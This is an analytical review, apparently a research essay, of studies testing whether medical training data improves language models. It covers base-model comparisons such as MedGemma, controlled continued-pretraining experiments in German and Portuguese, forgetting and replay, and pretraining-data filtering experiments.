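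Even with separate prompts, a zero-shot comparison is not always fair. Clinical-Camel beat its base model, Llama 2 70B, on seven of the eight clinical-note sets zero-shot, and therefore on at least two of the three sets also tested with examples. With three examples in the prompt, it won on none of those three and lost on two. Llama 2 had no instruction tuning, while Clinical-Camel's extra training included conversations. Most likely, Llama 2 picked up how to answer from the examples, which removed Clinical-Camel's advantage.

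According to Jeong and colleagues, none of the publications that introduced these medical models had tested whether the gains were statistically significant.

### Earlier and later studies of clinical tasks

Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, had already questioned the value of medical training. They tested models on 347 recent case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and 140 from *JAMA*, because the medical models were unlikely to have trained on them. In the most striking result, OpenBioLLM-8B scored 30% on the NEJM cases, against 64.3% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

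However, OpenBioLLM-8B was not built from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows some of Dorfner and colleagues' results alongside the base models that Jeong and colleagues list.

| Medical model | Actual base model | General model in the comparison | Medical score, NEJM (%) | General score, NEJM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 74.1 | 74.6 |
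| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 30.0 | 64.3 |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 37.2 | 46.4 |
| Meditron-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat | 4.9 | 26.8 |

Only OpenBioLLM-70B was compared with its actual base model, and the two scored almost the same. OpenBioLLM-8B and Meditron-7B were compared with "Instruct" and "chat" models, which have had their developers' post-training, but started from versions without it. Their low scores could therefore reflect weaker post-training as well as any harm from medical text. Dorfner and colleagues suggest that larger models lose less because further training changes their weights less, but the mismatched comparisons could also explain the difference.

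Meditron-7B also scored 2.4% on MedNLI, where guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. A lack of medical knowledge cannot explain a score that far below chance, so the model must usually have failed to give a recognisable answer.

In *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?*, Dada, Koraş and colleagues (2025) compared 12 medical models with general counterparts on six clinical tasks, and 11 of the medical models did worse. They point out that earlier favourable results came mainly from multiple-choice tests. Test format cannot fully explain the difference in results, because the medical models in Jeong and colleagues' study also did badly on multiple-choice questions about clinical notes.

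*Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar result for a task that seems better suited to these models. BioMistral, Meditron and OpenBioLLM did worse than general counterparts at checking whether articles about clinical trials reported the information they should. A model can check most of the criteria by searching the supplied text, so medical knowledge may not have helped much. Even so, the researchers were surprised, because the medical models had trained on very similar articles.

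### Medmarks: newer models and a different result

Warner and colleagues tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. They tested some models in several configurations, for a total of 71 entries. A program can check the answers in 19 of the benchmarks, such as those with multiple-choice questions or medical calculations. In the other 11, language models grade open-ended answers.

Medmarks ranks models by win rate, which has a different meaning here from the one in Jeong and colleagues' study. On benchmark $d$, the win rate of model $m$ is

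$$\text{WR}_d(m) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|-1}\sum_{m' \neq m} I_{m,m',d}$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all models, and $I$ is 1 if $m$ outscores $m'$, 0.5 if they tie and 0 if it scores lower. The overall win rate is an average across benchmarks that gives more weight to those with more questions, in proportion to the logarithm of the number. It therefore compares a medical model with every other model in the suite, and its base model is only one of them.

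On the checkable benchmarks, the medical models and their base models had these win rates:

| Base model | Medical model | Base win rate | Medical win rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 | +0.057 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 | +0.041 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | AntAngelMed 100B | 0.517 | 0.552 | +0.035 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Baichuan-M2 32B | 0.500 | 0.552 | +0.052 |
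| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Baichuan-M3 235B | 0.603 | 0.598 | −0.005 |

A newer version of MedGemma 4B had a win rate of 0.376. Baichuan-M3 trailed its base model slightly on these benchmarks but led on the open-ended ones, by 0.568 to 0.516.

The figures for AntAngelMed need some caution. The text and the full list of results in *Medmarks* give the win rates above, but a shorter table gives 0.489 for AntAngelMed and 0.487 for Ling Flash, almost no gain. The shorter table may date from another stage of the project. Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks* describes an earlier release with 20 benchmarks and 46 models, and win rates depend on which models and benchmarks are included.

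### Why the studies disagree

The two main studies have no medical models in common. Jeong and colleagues tested medical models from 2023 and 2024, while Warner and colleagues left out older medical models as outdated. Both results could therefore be right about the models they cover.

The newer models also had a different kind of extra training from the older ones, most of which relied heavily on journal articles. Google Research's *MedGemma* says the developers took care to preserve Gemma 3's general abilities. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a survey by Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), lists MedGemma under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not under continued pretraining, and lists Baichuan-M2 under all three. Much of the gain in Medmarks may therefore come from medical post-training.

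The studies also graded answers differently. Warner and colleagues noticed that medical models and small models often gave the right answer in the wrong format, so their program accepts an option letter, the option's text or both, and ignores many additions around the answer. Jeong and colleagues' main test was stricter. Much of the medical models' loss rate there came from unusable answers, so more forgiving grading would help the medical models most.

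Other choices in Medmarks could exaggerate or hide a benefit. Medmarks uses the same prompt for all models on each benchmark and counts any lead as a win, without a significance test. It also ran each model with its developer's recommended settings, so Gemma 3 sampled its answers with considerable randomness while MedGemma always chose the most probable next token.

MedGemma 27B also used 40.3 hours of computing time on the checkable benchmarks, compared with 6.3 hours for Gemma 3 27B. Since the two models are the same size, MedGemma probably wrote much longer answers. Longer reasoning can raise a score without any new training. Changing the reasoning setting of OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B from low to high raised its win rate from 0.482 to 0.536, and that increase of 0.054 is larger than MedGemma 27B's lead over Gemma 3.

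The same problem is more obvious in the Baichuan-M2 comparison, because Baichuan-M2 is a reasoning model and the version of Qwen2.5 used in the comparison is not.

Baichuan-M3's lead is on open-ended tasks, so the choice of grader also matters. Ren and colleagues had two models grade the same answers to 500 HealthBench items. GPT-4.1, the benchmark's official grader, scored them 0.247, while GPT-4.1-mini scored them 0.420. A more lenient grader would not necessarily change which of two models ranks higher, but a lead that depends on one or two graders is less secure than a lead on questions with fixed answers.

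### Exam gains and hospital records

Ren and colleagues tested small medical models on two kinds of task, so their study can show how much the results depend on the benchmark. They used eight existing question-answering benchmarks, mostly in exam style, and their own MR-Bench, which uses the records of 1,000 hospital admissions. In one MR-Bench task, the model sees a patient's diagnoses, procedures and notes but only part of the prescription list, and has to pick the missing drugs from eight options. In the other, it has to choose the procedures that the patient should have.

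MedGemma 4B averaged 51.6% on the existing benchmarks, compared with 44.0% for its base model, Gemma 3 4B. On MR-Bench, however, MedGemma scored 26.9% and Gemma scored 37.1%. Most of that gap came from the procedure task, where MedGemma scored 18 points lower than Gemma.

Gains also varied widely among the existing benchmarks. MedGemma led Gemma by 13.5 points on MedQA but by only 1.3 points on the medical part of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Ren and colleagues note that medical training data often comes from exams or is synthetic, so the models may have learned to handle exam questions better than hospital records.

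But medical training can also improve performance on hospital records. All nine medical models based on Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 improved on their base models' MR-Bench scores, by 23% to 52%. One of them, Med42-v2-8B, also won more often than it lost on clinical notes in Jeong and colleagues' study.

The base model explains part of this variation. HuatuoGPT-o1 is a medical training recipe that its developers applied to two general models. On MR-Bench, it raised Llama 3.1 8B from 28.5% to 37.3% but Qwen2.5 7B only from 40.4% to 41.0%. Qwen may already have had more of the medical knowledge that the recipe teaches, or more of the ability to handle long records and questions with several correct options.

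### How the gains compare with other differences between models

Warner and colleagues group their models by size. Average win rates on the checkable benchmarks rise from 0.373 for models below 7 billion parameters to 0.455 for the next group, 0.502 for those with 20 to 40 billion, and 0.546 for larger ones that fit on a single machine. The group of mostly leading commercial models averages 0.645.

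MedGemma 27B's gain over its base model is 15% of the whole range of 0.272, and MedGemma 4B's is 21%. The gain at 27B is slightly smaller than the step between the second and third size groups. The groups also differ in age and training, so the range does not measure the effect of size alone.

These percentages are only a rough guide, because a win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison. Eight of the 71 entries are versions of the same two Qwen3 30B models, and a model that overtakes one of them will probably overtake several. The published formula also fits the results poorly, since it implies that even the leader, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with a win rate of 0.663, loses to a third of the other entries on an average benchmark, including many much smaller models. The published figures may involve some further adjustment, so a gain in win rate is not a reliable measure of how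 many models were overtaken.

On the eight existing benchmarks used by Ren and colleagues, the largest accuracy gain of any medical model over its base was 9.8 points. Qwen3 4B Thinking, a general model, scored 18.5 points higher than Gemma 3 4B, which is about the same size. The larger Qwen3 8B, also without medical tuning, had a higher average score than every medical model in the study, both on these benchmarks and on MR-Bench.

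So the difference between two general models can be almost twice as large as the biggest gain from a medical version. Some of Qwen's lead may still come from medical text in its pretraining.

### What a paired comparison leaves out

A paired comparison does not measure $E$, the effect of domain data, because the base model had no extra training and so is not a matched control. If $C$ is the base model's training data, $D$ the medical data and $R$ the same amount of other data, the difference within the pair is

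$$S(C+D)-S(C) = \underbrace{S(C+D)-S(C+R)}_{E} + \big[S(C+R)-S(C)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the effect of further training on non-medical data. It can be positive if the base model was undertrained, or negative if further training makes the model forget something useful. Suppose medical text adds 3 points, but forgetting lowers the score by 3 points whatever text is used for further training. The medical model and its base model would then score the same, even though $E$ is 3.

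Warner and colleagues found that Baichuan-M3 seemed to have lost the ability to call external tools, such as a calculator, during its medical training. Experiments need to control the additional training text to separate this kind of damage from the effect of medical data.

The extra training in these pairs can be continued pretraining, post-training or both. Dorfner and colleagues noticed that models with only supervised fine-tuning seemed to lose less performance than those with continued pretraining. They thought they had too little data for a firm conclusion, and their mismatched base models make the pattern even harder to interpret.

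Finally, a pair measures the value of additional medical data on top of an unknown amount that the base model already had. Suppose, for illustration, that every doubling of the medical text in training adds 2 points to a score. Adding 10 billion medical tokens to a base model whose training already included 1 billion would raise its score by about 7 points, but if the training already included 270 billion, the gain would be about 0.1 points. The second pair would almost certainly tie, even though medical text contributed a great deal to both models' scores.

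## Experiments that add medical text to a general model

Comparing a medical model with its base model measures performance only before and after the extra training. In a dose-response experiment, researchers train one model on medical text, save copies at intervals during training and give every copy the same tests. If the scores are still rising at the end, more text would probably help. If they level off early, the rest of the corpus added little.

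Such a curve does not measure $E$, the effect of the medical data itself, unless it is compared with a matched control trained on the same amount of non-medical text. Doll and colleagues, who built the German medical corpus FineMed-de, ran this control on one model. Their follow-up gives detailed dose-response curves for eight models, including that one.

### From a medical corpus to a medical model

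A classifier first selected 7.3 million medical documents from a collection of German web pages. The classifier's accuracy is hard to establish.

In the second step, Doll and colleagues continued pretraining three general models that were already instruction-tuned: Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B. They trained each model on the corpus twice, for a total of 19 to 25 billion tokens depending on how the model split German words.

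Web pages are not conversations, so a model that trains on billions of tokens of them gets worse at following instructions. The third step, merging, is a cheap repair. A program combines the weights of the adapted model with those of the original, without any further training. Doll and colleagues used a method called spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP:

$$w(t) = \frac{\sin\big((1-t)\theta\big)}{\sin\theta}\,w_0 + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,w_1$$

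Here $w_0$ is a set of weights from the original model, $w_1$ is the corresponding set from the adapted model, and $\theta$ is the angle between them. Setting $t = 0$ gives the original weights, and $t = 1$ gives the adapted ones. If the two sets are similar, the result is almost an ordinary weighted average. Doll and colleagues used different values of $t$ for different parts of the network and 0.5 for the rest.

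They tested the models on German versions of three medical MMLU subjects and 500 MedQA questions. The table gives the average of the four scores.

| Model | Original (%) | After continued pretraining (%) | After merging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

The two small models gained more than 6 points and the large one gained 3. Almost all of the small models' gain came before merging.

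### Learning medicine or learning German

A model that trains on German medical pages gets practice in German as well as in medicine. To separate the two, Doll and colleagues drew a random sample of 10 billion tokens from the same web collection, without the medical filter. They trained another copy of Qwen2.5 7B on it with the same settings and for the same number of tokens. This is close to a matched control, and these were the results:

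| Test | Questions | Original (%) | General German (%) | Medical German (%) | General, merged (%) | Medical, merged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 135 | 54.1 | 56.3 | 62.2 | 55.6 | 65.2 |
| Clinical knowledge | 265 | 69.1 | 75.5 | 76.6 | 73.6 | 75.8 |
| College medicine | 173 | 63.0 | 61.8 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 65.9 |
| MedQA (German) | 500 | 50.2 | 53.2 | 52.6 | 54.4 | 54.2 |
| Average of the four tests | | 59.1 | 61.7 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 65.3 |

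Before merging, medical text raised the average by 5.8 points and general German text raised it by 2.6. The difference of 3.2 points is an estimate of $E$ and makes up 55% of the gain from medical text. After merging, the estimate falls to 2.3 points, or 38% of the gain.

Even these figures probably overstate the effect of the medical text. The average gives the 135 anatomy questions as much weight as the 500 from MedQA, and the medical corpus helped most on anatomy. Of all 1,073 questions, the original model got 616 right, the copy with general German text 649, and the copy with medical text 668. When every question counts equally, medical content therefore accounts for 19 of the 52 extra correct answers (37%), and for 14 of 58 (24%) in the merged models.

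Doll and colleagues write that the medical corpus clearly outperformed the unfiltered one on average. I would make a weaker claim, because the lead was 19 questions, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 15 if the two copies of the model disagreed on one question in five. On MedQA, the largest and hardest of the tests, the copy trained on general text scored slightly higher both before and after merging.

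The filter selected pages that were well written and scientific as well as medical, whereas the control was a random sample of ordinary web text. Some of the 3.2 points could therefore come from the quality of the writing. A better control would use equally well-written German pages on other subjects, such as engineering or law.

The results outside medicine also suggest that practice in German, or with the style of the tests, was part of the benefit. Medical training raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on a German translation of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 58.2% to 63.4%, although a model can learn little arithmetic from medical web pages. A French experiment also suggests that practice in the language of the test helps. *Biomed-Enriched* (2025) reports that, of several biomedical mixtures used to train OLMo 2 7B further, the French one gave the best results on a French medical exam.

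Doll and colleagues tested their models only in German. Testing them on the English originals of the same questions would help distinguish new medical knowledge from better German, because only the medical knowledge should improve their English scores.

### How quickly the gains arrive

In the follow-up, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight instruction-tuned Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, each for one pass over the 9.5 billion tokens of FineMed-de. They saved 18 copies of each model at increasing intervals during training, and merged each copy with the original model before testing it.

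The study measured accuracy on the same kinds of exam question as before, and the quality of free-text answers to 216 medical prompts. To judge quality, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini compared each answer with one from the unadapted model, presented in random order, and picked the better one or declared a tie.

To compare the speed of the two improvements, they fitted a saturating exponential to each curve:

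$$y(x) = y_0 + (A - y_0)\left(1 - e^{-x/\tau}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the number of training tokens in billions, $y_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the level that the curve approaches, and $\tau$ sets the speed. The equation describes steadily diminishing returns, in which each further billion tokens closes the same fraction of whatever distance remains. The model has 90% of its eventual gain when $e^{-x/\tau} = 0.1$, which gives

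$$c_{90} = \tau \ln 10 \approx 2.3\,\tau$$

The median $c_{90}$ was 1.7 billion tokens for the judge's preferences and 3.5 billion for exam accuracy. The preference median covers all eight models, but the exam median covers only six because the researchers discarded curves that the equation fitted badly.

Preferences levelled off first in five of those six models. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences lean consistently in one direction, gave $p = 0.06$. With only six pairs, the test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.03, so the experiment had little chance of a decisive result. The individual estimates are also imprecise. For Qwen3 0.6B, the $c_{90}$ for exam accuracy was 6.3 billion tokens, with a confidence interval from 3.8 to 13.7 billion. The upper end exceeds the amount of text in the experiment. Doll and colleagues describe the difference as a consistent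 tendency and do not claim a precise ratio.

Suppose the medians are right. After 1.7 billion tokens, a model with a $c_{90}$ of 3.5 billion for exams has made

$$1 - e^{-(1.7/3.5)\ln 10} \approx 67\%$$

of its exam gain. A model can therefore sound medical before it knows as much as it is going to, but by then it has usually learned something too. The equation gives only the timing, and the total gain may be small. Qwen3 8B had a $c_{90}$ of 2.6 billion tokens on exams, although its accuracy hardly changed.

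Several checks support the idea that the early gains are mostly in style. When GPT-5-mini scored the answers on separate qualities, helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early. Factuality kept rising to the end of training in the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, and followed the exam curves. Another check, which required no judge, compared how often each copy and its original used each token. This difference in vocabulary reached 90% of its final size after a median of 1.9 billion training tokens, close to the figure for preferences.

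The results were worse on HealthBench than on the exams. On 180 of its conversations, most of them machine-translated into German, only Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 0.6B scored higher than their original versions. These two models also had the clearest exam gains. The other three Qwen3 models scored lower than their originals.

In the first study, Mistral Small 24B did better on medical exams after adaptation, but another AI judge preferred the original model's answers.

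In the follow-up, the learning rate, which scales each weight update, shrank during training, so a curve may flatten partly because the model was changing less. Separate complete runs on 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion tokens would avoid this problem but take more compute. The follow-up also had no control model trained on general German text. The exam curves therefore combine the effects of learning medicine and learning German, and we don't know whether these appeared at the same points in training.

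### The gap to a larger general model

Doll and colleagues also compared each adapted model with the next larger general model in its family. The table gives their reported figures. A preference score of 0.5 means the judge rated the two models equally.

| Adapted model | Larger general model | Exam accuracy relative to the larger model | Preference score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | about 85% | – |
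| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | about 85% | – |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | at least 92.5% | 0.19 → 0.30 |
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | at least 92.5% | – |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | over 93% | – |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | – | 0.07 → 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | – | 0.26 → 0.46 |

The exam percentages are ratios of the small model's accuracy to the larger model's, not shares of the gap closed. If a small model improves from 48% to 51% and the larger one scores 60%, the ratio is 85%, but the training has closed only a quarter of the gap. A small model that started at 51% and did not improve would have the same ratio.

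The preference scores did improve. Qwen2.5 7B closed 0.20 of its 0.24 gap to parity with the 14B model, or 83%. Qwen2.5 3B closed 21% of its gap, and Qwen3 4B closed 35%. Much of this improvement may be in style, given how early preferences level off.

On the exams in the first study, the original Qwen2.5 7B scored an average of 12.9 points below Mistral Small 24B. The merged medical version closed 6.2 points of that gap, or 48%, while the merged control trained on general German text closed 3.9 points, or 30%. The medical content of the corpus therefore closed about 18% of the gap rather than the full 48%, and only 9% if every question counts equally.

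### Specialisation in larger models

*The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues, 2025) found evidence against the idea that medical text matters less as models grow. The study tested this idea because one might expect a large model to have room to learn both medicine and everything else.

The researchers started from Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and a collection of 58 billion tokens of Portuguese web text. They used classifiers to select 8.4 billion tokens each for medicine, law and accounting. At every size, they trained one model on each subset and one on the whole collection, all for the same total number of tokens. The specialised models therefore made seven passes over their subsets, while the general models made one pass over the whole collection.

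The medical test had 368 questions from the exams that foreign-trained doctors take to practise in Brazil. The researchers measured the probability $P$ that a model gave to the correct letter and reported the perplexity, which here is $1/P$, so lower is better. This measure can detect improvements too small to change which answer the model picks, but it does not show how many more questions the model would get right.

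The specialised models had lower perplexity than the general ones at all four sizes in all three subjects. In medicine and accounting, the advantage seemed to grow with model size. At 14 billion parameters, the law model reached its best score with 4.3 times less computation than its general counterpart, compared with 1.6 times less at 1.5 billion. These figures are for law only.

Malaquias Junior and colleagues emphasise law because their medical corpus was much less pure than their legal one. Their classifier rated pages from 0 to 5 for relevance. They kept legal pages scoring above 3, but the collection had so little medical text that they had to lower the threshold to 1.4 to get the same amount. Much of the medical corpus was therefore only loosely related to medicine, and purer text might have had a larger effect.

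Their design also tests something slightly different from the German control. The general models also saw each medical page once, mixed in with the rest of their training data. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of concentrating on those pages and repeating them, but gives little evidence about how a model that had never seen them would perform.

The study addressed the possibility that the classifiers had merely selected better writing. If they had, the specialised models should also have done better on Portuguese exams in other subjects, but the general models did better on those.

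Some evidence suggests that the benefit of specialised text persists between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, but each trend comes from four models and a single web collection. In the German study, the 24B model gained half as much as the 7B ones. But it started from a much higher score and had no control run, so its smaller gain does not show that greater size reduces $E$.

### Forgetting, and mixing in general text

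Extra training on one subject can overwrite what a model learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. These losses can lower the final score enough to cancel out the benefit of the medical text.

In the German models, continued pretraining usually lowered maths scores, and merging often reversed the loss. Mistral Small 24B's score on the German maths problems fell from 65.0% to 53.8% after continued pretraining, and merging raised it only to 56.9%. In the follow-up, maths scores fell in seven of the eight models before merging. After merging, five of those seven scored higher than their originals, while Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 0.5B scored slightly lower. Every merged model in the follow-up did at least as well as its original on average across five general tests.

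The maths scores should be read with some caution, because the unadapted Qwen2.5 7B scored 58.2% in the first study and 48.0% in the second, on what should be the same test. This ten-point difference is as large as most of the changes the researchers were measuring.

Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, had much less success with Italian. They trained six models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on about 406 million words of medical text, including emergency department records, and then fine-tuned them on tasks such as finding drug names in a document. They also fine-tuned copies that had not been trained on the medical text. Training on the medical text raised the score of one model, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, by 2.6 points and lowered the scores of the other five by between 5 and 21 points.

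Forgetting is a better explanation for the losses than unfamiliar answer formats, because fine-tuning gave both versions practice at the tasks. Ferrazzi and colleagues used a peak learning rate ten times as high as in the German studies and did not merge the resulting models with the originals. Their corpus also had only 8% as many words as FineMed-de. They had no control trained on general Italian text, so the losses do not establish that medical content was harmful.

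The usual way to reduce forgetting is replay, which means mixing some general text from earlier training into the medical text. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replay greatly reduces forgetting but can't eliminate it, because a model's capacity is limited. *Reading the News* (2026), which is about adapting models to Swedish journalism, cites work in which replaying only 1% of earlier examples helped. Developers who don't know what a base model was trained on usually substitute text from open corpora.

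Replaying general text during medical training makes it harder to measure what the medical text contributed. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes experiments by Kotha and Liang in which replaying general text also improved performance on the target task. If a developer adds a mixture of medical and general text and the medical score rises, the general text may have caused some of the gain. A fair control would keep the same replay text and replace only the medical text with other text.

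It is also unclear which models forget most. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites a 2023 finding that forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters. Malaquias Junior and colleagues found that their larger specialised models kept more of their English general knowledge than equally large models trained on unfiltered Portuguese. They attribute this to the specialised models reaching their best medical or legal score sooner, and so needing less of the training that causes forgetting.

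### Models already full of English medicine

All of these experiments further trained general models on text in a language that probably made up a small part of their original training. Malaquias Junior and colleagues chose Portuguese partly because they expected specialisation to have a pronounced effect in such a language. The gains may therefore be larger than English medical text would have produced in the same models.

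An older finding supports this. According to *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026), Gururangan and colleagues showed in 2020 that continued pretraining helps most when the new text is very different from what the model has already seen. Biomedical text gave the largest gains then, but general corpora were much smaller in 2020 than they are today.

Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *MedLLM*, measured how performance changed with the amount of English medical text, using a model of only 0.1 billion parameters. During training, the model's perplexity on held-out text from the medical corpus halved, from 27.3 to 13.6, which means it became much better at predicting such text. Its exam scores barely changed, with accuracy on MedMCQA going from 26.5% to 26.7% after 1.26 billion tokens, where guessing gives 25%. Rahman and colleagues conclude that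 the model learned the form of medical language without the facts, and that it was too small to store them.

This resembles the German result, but I doubt the corpus was medical enough to support the conclusion. Rahman and colleagues split general web text into 2 million pieces and, for each of three medical benchmarks, kept the half that most resembled its questions. Medical pages are only a few per cent of the web, so most of what they kept must have been about other subjects. They also report that the three selections barely overlapped and totalled 3 million distinct pieces, which is impossible with a pool of 2 million. The flat exam scores may show only that a tiny model learns little medicine from mostly non-medical text.

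A large English model's original corpus contains an unknown amount of medical text, which would make the effect of adding more hard to interpret. If the model's exam score stayed flat after training on another 10 billion medical tokens, the experiment could not show whether the new text was useless for the exam or the model had already learned nearly everything in it.

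## Experiments that change the training corpus

If a model already knows most of the medicine on an exam, removing medical text from its training corpus can reveal an effect that adding more would miss. Replacing the removed text with the same amount of other text keeps the quantity of data and the number of training steps equal, so neither can explain a difference in score.

### What the ideal experiment would cost

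In the ideal experiment, researchers would train two copies of a model from random weights, one on the normal corpus and the other on a corpus with every medical document replaced by equally well-written text on other subjects. Both copies would then get the same post-training, with enough multiple-choice practice that neither is at a disadvantage in the answer format. Repeating each run would show how much scores vary by chance.

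The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. *Biomed-Enriched* reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens took about 8,700 GPU-hours. At that rate, a model the size of Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, would need

$$8{,}700 \times \frac{70}{7} \times \frac{15{,}000}{33.6} \approx 39 \text{ million GPU-hours}$$

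Newer chips would need fewer hours, and a developer that had already trained the normal model would only have to train the second copy. Even so, few companies would spend this much on a deliberately worse model.

Researchers therefore train small models from scratch, change only the last phase of pretraining, or change only the fine-tuning data. Changing the fine-tuning data takes by far the least compute. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues needed 7 GPU-hours to fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus and 199 for the 70-billion-parameter version. But the last two methods leave in place whatever the model learned about medicine earlier.

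The drawback of small models is that they may score close to chance with or without medical text. Rahman and colleagues' 0.1-billion-parameter model averaged 37.0% on four benchmarks after fine-tuning. A version that skipped the medical training stage averaged 36.2%, but it also had 25,000 fewer training steps, which alone could explain such a small difference.

### Training from scratch without medical text

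In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) came close to the ideal experiment on a small scale. They tested whether developers could keep a model from learning a dangerous subject by filtering its pretraining data, using medicine as a harmless substitute. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with and without its medical content.

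They filtered the corpus in two ways. The first dropped every document that a classifier labelled as medical. The second kept the documents but stopped the model from learning to predict the medical tokens in them. The strictest version of the second method also replaced those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never saw them.

The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on MedQA and MedMCQA, substantially below the unfiltered model. Their scores on other subjects, including biology, did not drop noticeably. Hiding tokens leaves a model slightly less text to learn from, but a general shortage of training would have lowered the other scores too.

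Unfamiliarity with the answer format is also an unlikely explanation, because Rathi and Radford had fine-tuned these models on multiple-choice questions from several fields. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a similar check on models whose training data had hazardous biology filtered out. These models still did significantly worse on that subject after training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents.

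To measure how much the filtering set a model back, Rathi and Radford compared how well models predicted medical articles:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{computation used to train the filtered model}}{\text{computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well}}$$

For the largest model, dropping whole documents caused a slowdown by a factor of about 30, while replacing medical tokens caused one of more than 7,000. Much of what these models learned about medicine must therefore have come from passages in documents that the classifier did not label as medical. A count of medical documents would miss these passages.

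The slowdown also grew with model size. Larger models learn more medicine from unfiltered text, but filtering leaves them little medical text to learn from. The effect of removing nearly all medical text can therefore increase with size even if the effect of adding more decreases. But the slowdown measures text prediction, and Rathi and Radford did not test their smaller models on the exams because even the unfiltered ones were too weak.

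This is strong evidence that a model needs medical text to answer medical questions, and that general ability does not make up for a lack of it. It is much weaker evidence about the gap between two commercial models, since both were probably trained on a lot of medical text.

### Swapping the last phase of pretraining

*Essential-Web v1.0* describes an experiment that directly compares medical text with general text. Essential AI trained a 2.3-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens of DCLM-baseline, a general web corpus. It then trained separate copies on 80 billion more tokens each, gradually reducing the learning rate to zero. One copy continued on DCLM-baseline, and three switched to different collections of medical web pages. The company had removed from all the corpora any text that overlapped with the benchmarks.

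The three medical collections were TheBlueScrubs-v1, the medical pages of Essential-Web, and the subset of those pages that passed an additional filter for text resembling instructions and explanations. DCLM-baseline, a general corpus, was built with the same filter at the same threshold.

| Text in the last phase | CareQA (%) | MedMCQA (%) | MedQA (%) | PubMedQA (%) | MMLU medical (%) | Average (%) |
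|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (DCLM-baseline) | 26.9 | 31.6 | 25.9 | 70.6 | 31.0 | 37.2 |
| TheBlueScrubs-v1 | 25.1 | 32.2 | 25.3 | 69.2 | 25.7 | 35.5 |
| Essential-Web medical | 27.7 | 32.5 | 28.1 | 67.0 | 29.5 | 37.0 |
| Essential-Web medical, filtered | 31.5 | 32.7 | 30.1 | 68.6 | 39.2 | 40.4 |

Training on two of the three medical collections gave a lower average score than training on general text. TheBlueScrubs-v1 was at a disadvantage because it contains only 24 billion tokens, so the model had to repeat it more than three times. The unfiltered Essential-Web collection was large enough for a single pass, but training on it still gave no better results than general text.

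The fairest comparison is between DCLM-baseline and the filtered medical collection, since both passed the same filter. Training on the medical collection gave an average score 3.2 points higher, an estimate of $E$ for the last fifth of training. Filtering the medical text produced a similar gain, raising its average by 3.5 points. If Essential AI had compared filtered medical text with unfiltered general text, it could have mistaken the benefit of the filter for a benefit of medical content. The German experiment by Doll and colleagues has this weakness.

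Half of the 3.2-point advantage comes from the medical subjects of MMLU, where the filtered collection led by 8.2 points. It also led by more than 4 points on MedQA and on CareQA, another exam benchmark. The differences on MedMCQA and PubMedQA could be sampling error. Medical text probably helps less on PubMedQA because the benchmark supplies the evidence with the question.

These scores are still low. After 400 billion tokens of general web text, the baseline model did no better than guessing on MedQA, and the best medical collection raised its score to only 30.1%. A larger model might gain more from the same text because it can learn more facts, or less because it has already learned them. Essential AI reports only one training run for each collection, so the results do not show how much scores vary between runs.

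### Which medical text helps

Several experiments vary the kind of medical text used for training. *Biomed-Enriched* describes one where researchers trained OLMo 2 7B further on different mixtures of biomedical articles, using 33.6 billion tokens and the same settings each time. The original model averaged 59.1% on nine exam benchmarks. It averaged 60.4% after training on the unmodified collection of articles and 61.1% after training on the best mixture.

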